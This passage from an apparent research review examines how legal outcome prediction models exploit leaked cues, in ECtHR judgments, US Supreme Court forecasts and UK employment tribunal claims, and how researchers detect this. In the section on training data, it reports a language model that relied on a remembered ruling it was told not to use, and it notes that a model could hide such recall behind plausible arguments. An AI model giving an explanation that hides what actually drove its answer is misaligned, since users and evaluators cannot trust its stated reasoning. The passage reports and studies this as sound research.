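They used decision trees, which sort cases by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions. Here the questions asked whether a particular word occurred in the text, and each tree was three questions deep. Training picks the words that best separate the outcomes. The researchers noted those words, removed them from the texts and trained another tree, which had to use the next-best words. They repeated this several times. To avoid rare words that had separated the cases by luck, they also gave each word a score called local mutual information:

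LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(word given label) / p(word) ]

The logarithm is large when a word is much more common with one label than overall. Multiplying by the first term lowers the scores of rare words.

Ichim then marked the words on the list that a lawyer could not use in legal reasoning. For the question of whether there was any violation, these included "represented", "lawyer", "practising", "mr" and "paragraph". This takes an expert far less time than annotating thousands of cases, but some of the choices are debatable. For questions about particular articles, she also marked "religious", because the word alone does not indicate what the law requires, and "detained", which another lawyer might well keep in a case about the right to liberty.

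The last step was to train the model not to use the marked words. The model has two parts, an extractor that turns a text into a list of numbers and a classifier that predicts the outcome from those numbers. The researchers added small networks trained to predict from the same numbers which country the case was against, how long the text was, and which of the marked words it contained. If these networks succeed, the numbers still contain the unwanted information.

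In ordinary training, the computer calculates a gradient for each weight in the model, which shows how to change that weight to reduce the error. Santosh and colleagues put a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the added networks. It passes the numbers forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number the researchers choose. The added networks keep getting better at detecting the cues, while the extractor changes in whatever way makes the cues harder to detect. In effect, the extractor learns to minimise

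error in predicting the outcome − λ × error in detecting country, length and marked words

Researchers call this adversarial training because the two sides work against each other. If it succeeds, the classifier has to base its answer on something else.

To find out whether that something else was legally relevant, Ichim went through 25 test cases and marked the paragraphs that pointed towards a violation. The researchers estimated how much each paragraph had contributed to the model's prediction. If Ichim had marked six paragraphs in a case, for example, they took the six with the highest estimates and counted how many she had also marked.

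| Model | Macro-F1 | Overlap with the expert's paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs chosen at random | – | 28.2% |
| Ordinary training | 0.812 | 29.7% |
| Trained without paragraph numbers | 0.827 | 31.5% |
| Without paragraph numbers, plus adversarial training | 0.815 | 34.5% |

The ordinary model did barely better than chance at finding the paragraphs an expert considered important, although its macro-F1 was above 0.8. The full remedy raised the overlap with the expert's choices by almost five points and barely changed the macro-F1. With only 25 cases, each overlap figure has a standard error of three to four points. The improvement from adversarial training was statistically significant on the test cases, but not on another 25 cases from the validation set. On the task of naming the articles violated, the overlap also rose, from 40.1% to 46.0%, compared with 36.7% for random choice.

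Even after this work, about two-thirds of the paragraphs that mattered most to the model were ones that Ichim had not marked. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the model had shifted to other irrelevant cues that their trees had missed. But the figure does not show that two-thirds of the model's reasoning was wrong. Ichim alone marked these cases, she already knew many of the decisions, and nobody had measured how far a second expert would agree with her. The estimates of what each paragraph contributed are also imprecise.

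Later work suggests that imprecise measurement is not the whole explanation. *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques* (2026) used a new set of ECtHR cases and identified the pieces of text that best accounted for each prediction. Tests indicated that these pieces did drive the models' answers, but they differed substantially from the reasons legal experts would give.

### Judgments in a language model's training data

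A large language model may have learned the result of a case during training. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) notes that US federal decisions are free of copyright and available on several websites, so language models have "almost certainly seen the original opinion". For that study, OpenAI's o1 model summarised 500 cases and changed the names of the people and companies. Its instructions were to present both sides' arguments with equal strength and not to hint at the ruling. New names make a case harder to recognise, but a summary of a judgment still relies on the facts the court chose to include.

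*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes the case of Joyce Hargress, who appealed to a US federal court after the authorities refused her disability benefits. The researchers told a model to predict the result using only information from before December 29, 2017, two months before the court ruled against her. The model put her chance of winning at zero, and all five statements in its explanation described the court's ruling. When a checking step rejected those statements, the model wrote a new explanation based on the usual standard of review and the earlier findings in her case, and put her chance at 15%. The first answer scores better because it was certain and correct, but it relied on the ruling it was supposed to predict.

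The model also got the date of the ruling wrong by almost seven weeks. Some of what it appeared to recall may therefore have been a guess, perhaps based on the fact that such appeals often fail.

Zhang and colleagues measure the problem by splitting a model's explanation into separate statements and finding out when each one first became public. They also estimate each statement's influence on the prediction with its Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that statement joins the others, taken over every possible order. The leakage rate is then

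total influence of statements from after the cut-off date / total influence of all statements

In the Hargress example the five statements had equal influence and all came from after the cut-off, so the rate was 100%.

That case was extreme. Across 100 recent US Supreme Court cases, the average rate was 11.7% when the model was only told to respect the date. A system that searched for older evidence and filtered out later information cut this to 5.9%, and the quality of the predictions hardly changed (0.815 before and 0.818 after, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.75). But on a task that nobody could have done well in advance, ranking company shares just before the Covid-19 pandemic, the score fell from 0.704 to 0.613. Zhang and colleagues conclude that memory adds little in Supreme Court cases because precedents and earlier proceedings already provide good evidence.

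This is somewhat reassuring, but the filter can only block leaked statements that a model writes down. A model that remembers a ruling could still choose the answer it remembers while offering respectable arguments that predate the cut-off.

Giving the model web search raised the leakage rate in the Supreme Court cases to 32.5%, even with a date filter, because some pages carry the wrong date or have been edited since they were published. In the Hargress case, the search returned court records that contained the ruling.

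Changing the names in a case is an easier check. Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, had a language model replace case names and citations with plausible inventions while keeping the facts and structure of the text. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) applied a similar check to a task in which a model reads a passage from a judgment and picks which of five legal rulings the passage cites. Given only the citation, without the passage, the strongest models chose correctly about three times in four, so they had clearly memorised a great deal of case law. But changing the names and citations in the full passages lowered the models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points. They could apparently do most of the task from the passage itself, although the check cannot rule out that they had seen the same passages in training.

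Another check compares a model's scores on material from before and after its training cut-off. Kapoor and colleagues mention that the original GPT-4, released in 2023, solved most problems on a programming competition site from before its cut-off but failed on newer ones. A sudden drop like this is strong evidence of contamination. The absence of a drop is much weaker evidence that there was no contamination, because developers may keep training a model after its official cut-off, sometimes on questions users have typed in.

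For court cases, the comparison requires enough judgments from after the cut-off, and these can be scarce. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, the model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, later than some of the judgments in the test. Medvedeva and McBride recommend the slower method of collecting documents on pending cases, recording the model's predictions, and waiting for the court to decide.

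## How well do models forecast cases that are not yet decided?

To test a forecast, researchers need documents that existed before the decision. Courts seldom publish these, but the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR) posts summaries of some applications years before it rules. Researchers can therefore train one model on the early summaries and another on the final judgments in the same cases, then compare the scores. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues did this in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court*.

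### One case, two documents

The ECtHR rejects most applications early and sends roughly 15–20% to the government concerned for a response. It then publishes a "communicated case", which summarises the events as the applicant described them and lists the court's questions to the government. In a case against Hungary, for instance, the court asked whether cramped prison conditions had subjected the applicants to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court then examines the government's side, and its eventual judgment gives a new account of the facts that covers both sides.

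Medvedeva and colleagues used application numbers to match communicated cases with their outcomes. The models' input for forecasting was the communicated case, including the questions, while their input for classification was only the facts section of the final decision. A case counted as a violation if the court found that the state had violated at least one article. Applications the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits counted as "no violation".

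The test cases always came from a later year than the training cases. To test on cases from 2019, for example, the researchers trained on cases decided from 2000 to 2018. They also dropped older violation cases from the training set until both outcomes were equally common.

They compared three models. The simplest was a support vector machine (SVM) like the one from 2016, which counted sequences of one to five words. H-BERT was a version of the fact-by-fact model from Chalkidis and colleagues, limited here to the first eight facts. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, read only the first 512 word pieces of each document. In the table, the first macro-F1 in each pair is for final judgments and the second is for communicated cases:

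| Test year | Training cases | Test cases | SVM | H-BERT | LEGAL-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 447 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.58 |
| 2017 | 976 | 503 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.84 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.64 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 519 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.86 / 0.64 |
| 2019 | 1,806 | 540 | 0.79 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| 2020 | 2,264 | 509 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.57 / 0.57 |

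Medvedeva and McBride cite H-BERT's drop from 0.92 on final judgments to 0.64 on cases not yet decided. That result is for 2019, the year with the model's largest gap. For 2016 to 2018, it scored 0.82–0.84 on final judgments and 0.66–0.67 on undecided cases. In 2020 the gap disappeared because the scores on final judgments fell sharply.

The more complex models were better only at classification. From 2016 to 2019, they beat the SVM by 0.05 to 0.13 on final judgments. On communicated cases, H-BERT stayed within 0.02 of the SVM, and LEGAL-BERT scored below the SVM every year. A developer who chose a model by its score on judgments in 2018 would have picked LEGAL-BERT, which had the lowest forecasting scores of the three. More training data didn't obviously improve forecasting. H-BERT scored 0.66 with 640 training cases and 0.60 with 2,264, although the test years also differed.

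### Why the scores fell

Medvedeva and colleagues thought the gap suggested that the final ruling affects how the court words the facts. But a communicated case also contains less information than a judgment. It is a little shorter, gives only the applicant's side and is written before the court investigates. The lower scores could therefore reflect this missing information as well as the removal of hints about the ruling.

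To check the effect of length, the researchers cut text from the middle of the judgments' facts sections until they were about as long as the communicated cases. The SVM's macro-F1 hardly changed in 2018 (0.78 before, 0.77 after) or 2020 (0.62 and 0.61), and in 2019 it rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The other two models had fixed input limits, so extra length could not have helped them much. The amount of text is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. However, the cut was small, since the facts sections averaged 2,000 words and the communicated cases 1,800. The test also could not measure the effect of differences in content, because a complaint and a court's findings of the same length can contain very different information.

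*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) explains that a judge first determines the facts from the evidence and then applies the law to them. A model that reads a finished judgment already has the judge's findings of fact, so it does not have to work them out from the evidence.

An invented calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that every case depends on one disputed fact, and that a model given the court's finding on it gets the outcome right 92% of the time. Suppose also that a wrong finding reverses the model's answer. If the model can guess the finding correctly from the early summary in 68% of cases, its accuracy will be

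0.68 × 0.92 + 0.32 × 0.08 ≈ 0.65

H-BERT's actual accuracies in 2019 were 92% on judgments and 65% on communicated cases, so lost information could in principle produce the whole drop without any leakage. The assumption is extreme for the ECtHR, because national courts have usually settled the factual disputes by the time a case gets there. Still, we cannot infer how much leakage there was from the size of the drop alone. *Legal Fact Prediction* proposes treating the prediction of the court's findings as a separate task, which would help to distinguish the effects of lost information from those of leakage.

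Medvedeva and colleagues give some evidence that missing information mattered. On communicated cases, all three models had a higher F1 for violations than for non-violations, and Medvedeva and colleagues attribute this to the one-sided summaries. The SVM's results fit this explanation well, since in 2019 it found 77% of the violations but only 53% of the non-violations. H-BERT's results fit it poorly, since it found 63% of the violations and 67% of the non-violations. Its F1 was higher for violations mainly because there were more of them in the test.

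There is also reason to suspect leakage, though perhaps not through slanted drafting. LEGAL-BERT was given only about the first fifth of an average facts section and still scored 0.90 on the 2019 judgments. Medvedeva and colleagues note that the opening facts generally cover the procedure and the applicant, while the events behind the complaint come later. A model that had to weigh the merits should do poorly with only that opening.

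Differences in layout between inadmissible cases and full judgments could explain this. Santosh and colleagues found such differences in another ECtHR dataset, and the "no violation" cases here also included inadmissible applications, so the models may have learned to recognise the type of document. Communicated cases are all the same type of document whatever their outcome, so this clue would not have been available for forecasting. Removing the stock phrases and paragraph numbers from the judgments and rerunning the comparison could test this explanation.

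The 2020 results are also easier to understand if the models relied on some superficial cue. H-BERT identified 93% of violations in the 2019 judgments but only 38% in the 2020 judgments, while still identifying 92% of the non-violations in 2020. This imbalance could mean that something the model associated with violations had changed. But Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length, vocabulary and format of the judgments, the mix of countries and the court's policies, and found no explanation. They treat the year as an anomaly. The forecasting scores fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 between 2019 and 2020, so the problem mostly affected the models that used judgments as input.

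The cause of the drop matters less to an applicant's lawyer than to a researcher, because the lawyer has to work with the information available before the ruling. The forecasting score is the relevant one for her, though it may somewhat understate the accuracy she can expect if she has also read the government's reply.

### Complaints, briefs and lower-court rulings

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers and found 12 with data suitable for forecasting, seven of which used text. The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56% and 79%. The highest score came from a model of US asylum decisions that also used weather and news trends. The range is only a rough guide, because the papers used different measures and some courts are harder to predict than others. Three more papers might also qualify, but their data are private, so Medvedeva and McBride could not tell whether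 all the information predated the judgments.

Two groups tried to predict the outcomes of appeals from the lower court's ruling. In German tax law, Waltl and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.57. A Brazilian study reported a Matthews correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. Its title says the model predicted outcomes better than human experts. Such studies include only cases someone chose to appeal, so their scores may not apply to a client who is still deciding whether to appeal.

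Parties' own documents have given similar results. *Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) used briefs to predict whether US judges would grant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial, and reached a Matthews correlation of 0.48. The best predictors were citation measures, including how often a brief cited earlier cases and how often other briefs cited those same cases. Tippett and colleagues suggest that good lawyering may depend mainly on good legal research. The citations may also reflect which side had the stronger case to begin with, since it is easier to find precedents for a good argument.

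In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) used about 10,800 complaints from US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. They removed background about the parties so that a model could not learn which companies tend to lose. Models that read the facts and allegations together were right about 63% of the time, and the best model that read single allegations was right 67% of the time. Always predicting that the plaintiffs would lose would have been right 51% of the time. Human experts who tried a random sample were right 53% of the time.

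The experts' poor result is less surprising given what they had to predict. Semo and colleagues counted a settlement as a win and an uncontested dismissal as a loss, and these outcomes made up 91% of the cases. The models were therefore mostly predicting whether the parties would settle, which can depend on money and patience as much as on the law. A settlement can also be a poor result for the plaintiffs, even though it counted as a win. The researchers tested the models by cross-validation, not on later years, so the scores may overstate how well the models would predict new cases.

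Branting and colleagues (2020) tested six models on complaints that people had made to a US bar association about their lawyers. The models had to predict whether the association would investigate or close each complaint, using information from successive stages of its work. Medvedeva and colleagues report that the best weighted F1 was 0.52 from the text of the complaint. It rose to 0.55 with details such as the lawyer's history, and to 0.70 with codes that staff had assigned to the allegations. The large improvement came when the models could use an expert's assessment of the complaint. Only the lower scores are relevant to someone deciding whether to complain, because staff have not yet seen the complaint.

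### A hundred thousand ordinary lawsuits

A more recent test, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary civil lawsuits from the first filing onwards. It uses 835,190 filings and orders from 102,721 cases in 12 US states. After each new document, the model estimated the probabilities of a win for the plaintiff, a loss for the plaintiff and a settlement.

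A language model first answered a fixed set of questions about each document and wrote a short summary. The system then turned the text of the case so far into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. It used these to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar earlier cases and recorded how often the plaintiffs had won them. A set of decision trees combined this information with details such as the area of law, the types of parties, and the records of the judge and law firms.

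Lera and colleagues took several precautions against leakage. They excluded the document that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after its date. The comparisons with similar cases, judges and law firms used only cases that had ended before the new one began. They trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the rest. A small gap remains, because a long case in the training set could have ended after a test case started, so a real user would not yet have known the earlier case's outcome.

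The model was right for 61% of documents, while always predicting a settlement would have been right for 45%. Long cases count for more in the 61% because they contain more documents, and they are also harder to predict. When the model predicted a win for the plaintiff, it was right 77% of the time, but it predicted a win for only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win.

The model's probabilities are more useful than this average suggests. When it gave a win a probability above 90%, it was right for 97% of documents, and for losses it was right for 95%. It made forecasts this confident for about one document in twenty. A lawyer could reasonably use them to bet on the outcome, as long as her case resembles those in the test.

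These forecasts are not good evidence that the model weighed the merits. The five most important inputs were all win rates in similar earlier cases. Lera and colleagues compare this to the way lawyers reason by analogy, but a lawyer also has to ask whether a similarity matters legally, while the system measures how similar two texts are. Many state-court cases are routine claims by companies against people without lawyers, and a model can predict the usual result of such a claim without taking into account that this defendant has already paid.

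The study also bears on the ECtHR results, because it shows what happened to the forecasts as the court record grew. Lera and colleagues measured the model's uncertainty by its entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

The three values of p are the probabilities of the three outcomes. Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all the probability to one outcome and about 1.10 when it assigns the three equal probabilities. Among cases of similar length, average entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from the early filings to the late ones. The extra documents included replies from the other side and rulings on motions, but they did not make the forecasts more certain on average.

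This gives some reason to doubt that one-sided summaries explain all of the drop at the ECtHR. But the evidence is weak because the courts are very different and entropy measures a model's confidence, not its accuracy. The US filings also lacked the court's final findings of fact, which may be the most useful information in a judgment.

### Language models and the US Supreme Court

Most tests of current language models on undecided cases concern the US Supreme Court, which publishes briefs and transcripts before it rules. Stiglitz's model predicted 82% of 56 cases correctly. The court reversed the lower court in 41 of them, so a program that always answered "reverse" would have got 73% right, five cases fewer than the model. The model correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals and 7 of the 15 decisions to affirm, but only one of the six unanimous decisions to affirm. Stiglitz thinks that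 when the evidence in a case was weak, the model relied on the court's tendency to reverse.

Comparing a model's errors with those of its majority baseline makes results from different courts easier to compare. Always answering "reverse" would have produced 15 errors, and Stiglitz's model made 10, a third fewer. The same calculation for some of the other tests gives:

| Test | Accuracy | Majority baseline | Errors compared with baseline |
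|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR final judgments, 2019 (H-BERT) | 92% | 58% | 81% fewer |
| ECtHR communicated cases, 2019 (H-BERT) | 65% | 58% | 17% fewer |
| ECtHR communicated cases, 2020 (H-BERT) | 62% | 67% | 15% more |
| US class actions, facts and allegations (Semo and colleagues) | 63% | 51% | 25% fewer |
| US civil filings (Lera and colleagues) | 61% | 45% | 29% fewer |
| US Supreme Court, 2024 term (Stiglitz) | 82% | 73% | 33% fewer |

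The ECtHR forecasts look worse here than they should, because the researchers balanced the training cases, so the models could not learn that violations were more common. Even so, the Supreme Court result (82%) is much closer to the result for ordinary lawsuits (61%) here than in raw accuracy. None of the forecasting results comes near the 81% reduction on finished judgments.

Stiglitz guarded against contamination by keeping the 2024 term out of the training data, and the underlying language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, came out before that term began. The inputs also excluded press commentary. But Stiglitz used other language models to extract the legal stakes from the briefs, and if any of them had been trained on text about the 2024 rulings, that could have affected what they extracted.

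Stiglitz also excluded the date of the decision, because a long wait can be a sign that the justices disagree. He reran the method from *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* on the 2024 term, and it scored 75%. When he limited it to information known at oral argument, it scored 73%, the same as always predicting "reverse".

Other researchers describe a case to a general-purpose model and ask what the court will do. Stiglitz reports that Haim and colleagues (2026) tested several models this way on the term that began in 2023. The models predicted between 76% and 82% of cases correctly, slightly below the human crowd. The court had finished that term by the summer of 2024, so whether the result measures forecasting depends on whether each model's training data ended before the decisions. Zhang and colleagues found less leakage in legal forecasts than in the other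 kinds they tested, although there were extreme examples, such as the Hargress case.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four came out before the term began, so their original training could not have included its rulings, but a model with web search could still have found them. Newer models have since replaced all four.

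Stillwell and Harrington found that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the models' accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from the court's ordinary ideological alignment, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the court later decided on narrow, technical grounds. A lawyer forecasting those cases would have needed to know which technical issue might be decisive, but the models' reliance on ideology led them away from it.

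In April 2026, Justice Sotomayor said of AI forecasts of Supreme Court rulings, "It shows we're way too predictable," according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings*. She worried that the justices might not be open enough to new ideas. In Stiglitz's test, her votes and Justice Jackson's were the easiest to predict, at 86% correct.

The safest protection against contamination is to publish a forecast before the court rules. The Economist has done this with SCOTUSbot, which builds a simulated version of each justice from their votes, speeches and writings. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* includes SCOTUSbot's forecast for a pending case about whether the president could dismiss a governor of the Federal Reserve. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited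 the public to compete with language models on cases from the same term.

National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) describes a smaller experiment in which three commercial legal platforms, CoCounsel, Harvey and Protégé, forecast the ruling in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police in that case had obtained Google location data for phones near a bank robbery. Each platform received the same briefs, court records and transcript of oral argument, with an instruction to use nothing else. The forecasts appeared on June 17, 2026, while the case was pending, so the platforms could not have had access to the ruling.

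All three platforms predicted that the court would reverse, although 14 of the 15 appeal judges had voted the other way. A program that always answers "reverse" would have made the same forecast. With one case and one run per platform, even a correct forecast would be very weak evidence of their accuracy.

Two of the platforms predicted the same 5–4 split, with the same justices on each side, but explained Justice Alito's vote differently. Both predicted that he would vote against Chatrie and might rely on the police officer's good faith. But one also predicted he would find that Chatrie had no protected privacy interest in the data, while the other predicted he would accept the warrant as reasonable or specific enough. A lawyer preparing for a similar case would need to know which of these arguments to answer, but the two forecasts would get the same score if only votes were counted.

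## How much do models rely on phrases that give the outcome away?

Models score lower on documents written before a decision than on judgments, but the earlier documents also contain less information. Another way to measure leakage is to remove only the phrases that reveal the result from the same texts and see how far the score falls. Watson and colleagues did this with UK Employment Tribunal decisions, for which researchers rarely have access to the original claim forms. They found that a model given only 200 short phrases scored fairly well, but that removing those phrases hardly lowered the score of a model that had the rest of the text.

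### Claims, summaries and labels

The dataset contains 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments, and each claim has its own outcome. For each claim, the models get only a description, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts that averages about 80 words.

The summaries and claim descriptions both come from finished judgments. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the summaries, with a prompt meant to exclude statements of the outcome. But GPT-4 processed the whole judgment, including the result, so the result could influence which facts it selected, just as it can influence which facts a judge selects. Watson and colleagues used another language model, DeepSeek, to write the claim descriptions and to label 32,030 training claims as "win", "loss" or "other". A human expert determined the outcomes of the 1,128 test claims from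 the full judgments.

Two PhD students specialising in employment law read the same short texts as the models. They predicted the outcome of each test claim and marked the claims whose text revealed it. In total, 289 claims (26%) were marked by at least one student, so the prompt had not kept the outcome out of every text.

### A model that reads three words at a time

The model that Watson and colleagues examined most closely uses trigrams, which are sequences of three consecutive words. "The claimant failed to attend" contains three of them: "the claimant failed", "claimant failed to" and "failed to attend". The model uses the 5,000 most frequent trigrams and gives each one a value for each text. In its basic form, the calculation is

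value = count in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the trigram)

The logarithm reduces the value of phrases that occur in nearly every text. Like the 2016 model of human rights cases, this model then adds up weighted values, but it has a separate set of weights for each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total.

DeepSeek then classified each of the 5,000 trigrams as explicit leakage, implicit leakage or no leakage, without access to the weights or the outcomes. It flagged 200 (4%), including "sought to amend", "respondents failed to" and "claimant failed to". The flagged phrases were more likely than the others to have very large weights in the trigram model.

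### Three tests of the flagged phrases

| Version of the trigram model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all 5,000 phrases | 0.6227 |
| Trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 0.5607 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested with the flagged ones masked | 0.6085 |
| Retrained without the flagged phrases | 0.6162 |

Training a model on the flagged phrases alone shows whether they are enough to predict the outcome. Given the dataset's mix of outcomes, a program that always answered "loss" would score about 0.22. Training on the 200 flagged phrases improved on that baseline by about 85% as much as training on all 5,000 phrases did.

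Masking the phrases in the test claims lowered the ordinary model's score by 1.4 points out of 100, which shows how much it depends on them when it makes a prediction. Retraining a model without the phrases tests how well it can predict if it never learns to use them. The retrained model scored only 0.65 points below the original.

A model can predict outcomes well from these phrases alone, yet do almost as well without them, if the rest of the text contains much the same information. A summary with the words "claimant failed to" may also mention a missed deadline, and either could be enough to predict a loss.

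Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leaked information when they can, but that useful signal remains after that information is removed. Steffek (2026), one of the researchers, puts the second point more strongly in the presentation *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, saying that "shortcut learning can be remedied".

The masking result only weakly supports the first conclusion. Macro-F1 scores don't convert exactly into a number of claims, but if they were accuracies, a drop of 1.4 points would be about 16 of the 1,128 test claims, and the loss after retraining would be about seven. Differences this small could easily change with another test set. Watson and colleagues nevertheless warn that such a model can rely "heavily" on a small set of revealing phrases. That description better fits the human rights model, which did little better than guessing once Santosh and colleagues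 deleted the paragraph numbers.

### Leaky and clean claims

Watson and colleagues also compared the models' scores on the 289 claims marked as leaky with their scores on the other 839. They describe the scores on leaky claims as "substantially higher" for every standard classifier except one, but show the sizes of the gaps only in a chart. The exception, a model that counted single words, scored 0.01 lower on the leaky claims. They suggest it could not represent revealing phrases such as "judgment for claimant".

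The leaky claims may have been easier for other reasons. For example, if a summary mentions that the tribunal struck out a claim, the case may have had an obvious procedural defect that made the result easy to predict anyway. The single-word model's results are some evidence against this, because claims that were easier in general should have been easier for that model too. A stronger test would be to mask the flagged phrases and see whether the gap closes.

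The gap could also understate the leakage. Watson and colleagues treat the marked claims as covering both explicit and implicit leakage, but they told annotators to mark a claim only if the text explicitly revealed the outcome. Claims with subtler hints may therefore have counted as free of leakage.

### Do the flagged phrases reveal the result?

The model trained on the flagged phrases scored too well for those phrases to have helped only with the marked claims. Suppose they appeared only in the 26% of claims marked as leaky, and the model got all of those right. The other 74% would look identical to the model, so it would have to give them all the same answer. If both groups had the same mix of outcomes and that answer was "loss", its macro-F1 would be

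(0.72 for losses + 0.41 for wins + 0.41 for other) / 3 ≈ 0.51

The actual score was 0.56, so the phrases probably helped with claims in which neither annotator saw the outcome, either because the phrases subtly leak it or because some of them are legitimate information.

One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", counted strongly towards a win. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) lists "Unauthorised deductions" as a type of complaint, accounting for 13% of complaints received on the tribunal's newer case system from January to March 2026. A worker whose employer has withheld pay knows before she files that she is making this kind of claim. But nearly the same words can also state the result, as in *Mr A Smith v ICPS Business Management Ltd* (2026), where the tribunal upheld the claim and found that the employer had "made unauthorised deductions from his wages". A trigram model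 cannot distinguish an allegation of an unauthorised deduction from a finding that there was one.

The type of claim alone is a useful predictor. New Law Journal's *Low rate of success for discrimination claims* (2014) reports that 22% of the discrimination claims that tribunals heard in one year succeeded, compared with 62% of all other claims. A phrase that names a more successful type of claim could get a large weight without revealing the decision. Relying on it would be a shortcut, because workers don't win simply by making that type of claim, but it would not be leakage.

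Comparing claims of the same type could separate the two explanations. If "unauthorised deduction from" still predicted wins among claims about unpaid money, its weight would not come only from the type of claim. The data for this comparison already exist, because the expert who labelled the test claims also sorted them into six categories, including one for money owed.

Other flagged phrases are ambiguous too. "Claimant failed to" could come from a finding that the claimant failed to prove her case, or from the employer's complaint that she failed to turn up for work.

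A law professor and a law PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories. When the two kinds of leakage counted as one category, the reviewers agreed with each other on 73% of the phrases. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%.

DeepSeek had flagged 20 of these phrases, so the professor must have rejected between four and 14 of them. If the professor agreed that all ten unflagged phrases were harmless, only six of the 16 matches were flagged phrases, so the professor rejected the other 14. If the professor considered all ten to be leakage, all 16 matches were flagged phrases, so the professor rejected four.

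Watson and colleagues reply that their tests need to cover most of the strong cues and do not need every flag to be right. This is a reasonable defence of masking a few harmless phrases, but missed cues are a bigger problem for the claim that useful signal survives. The ten unflagged phrases in the sample represented 4,800 unflagged phrases in the full list, so each one that really was leakage would suggest that DeepSeek had missed roughly 480.

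Overlapping phrases could also weaken the masking. "Unauthorised deduction from wages" contains the trigrams "unauthorised deduction from" and "deduction from wages". If DeepSeek flagged only one of them, the model could still use the other.

### Why the models beat the human experts

The best models had a macro-F1 of about 0.62, while the two PhD students scored about 0.51. Watson and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are better at legal reasoning, and the details of the test support that warning.

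The trained models had learned from 32,030 labelled claims, while the students worked from written definitions of the outcomes. Watson and colleagues write that every model beat the experts, but DeepSeek's predictions scored only 0.47 without examples. They scored 0.54 with five labelled examples in the prompt. Five examples can't teach a model much employment law, so they probably helped mainly by showing DeepSeek which labels usually go with which kinds of text.

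Some of the labels also had little to do with the merits. A claim counted as a loss if the worker withdrew it or settled, and as a win if the employer failed to respond in time. A student could judge the merits correctly and still predict the wrong label because the parties had settled.

Macro-F1 may also make the students look worse at predicting winners than they were. "Other" outcomes made up only 12% of claims but counted for a third of the score. In an earlier test by Xie and colleagues, two employment law PhD students predicted the outcomes of 1,371 whole cases from the same kind of summary. Their F1 was 0.71 for wins and 0.80 for losses, but zero for "other" because they identified none of the 11 cases. Someone with those three scores in the newer test would have a macro-F1 of

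(0.71 + 0.80 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.50

This is almost exactly what the students scored in the newer test, although their scores for each outcome may have been different.

In the earlier test, the humans were right 69% of the time, compared with 62% for the best model. The two tests used different labels, models and measures, so they don't show why the order changed.

The humans in the earlier test also marked the cases they found hard to predict. They were right in only 48% of those, so they could tell to some extent when the summary was not enough. Xie and colleagues note that the summaries can omit decisive details, such as when a worker filed a claim that the tribunal dismissed as late. A lawyer advising a client would ask for the date, but neither the experts nor the models could ask questions in these tests.

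### What the remaining signal might be

The retrained model's score of 0.6162 shows that the summaries contain information beyond the flagged phrases. Watson and colleagues call this information "genuine legal signals" in one passage, but the test shows only that it predicts the outcome. Some of it could come from missed leakage or from differences in success rates between types of claim.

Those success rates may not apply to someone deciding whether to make a claim. *Online tribunal judgments and the limits of open justice* (Adams, Adams-Prassl and Adams-Prassl, 2021) reports that the number of judgments published online in the financial year 2018/19 was 71% of the number of cases the tribunals disposed of, and that it is unclear how the tribunals choose what to publish. Xie and colleagues then dropped the one-page judgments, many of which recorded simple procedural decisions, which cut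 their collection from 52,339 cases to 19,090.

Many disputes also end without a hearing. In *The truth about whistleblowing cases success rates at hearing*, the barrister Joseph England cites official figures for 2020–21 showing that 61% of whistleblowing claims ended in conciliation or withdrawal, while workers won 3% at a hearing and lost 10%.

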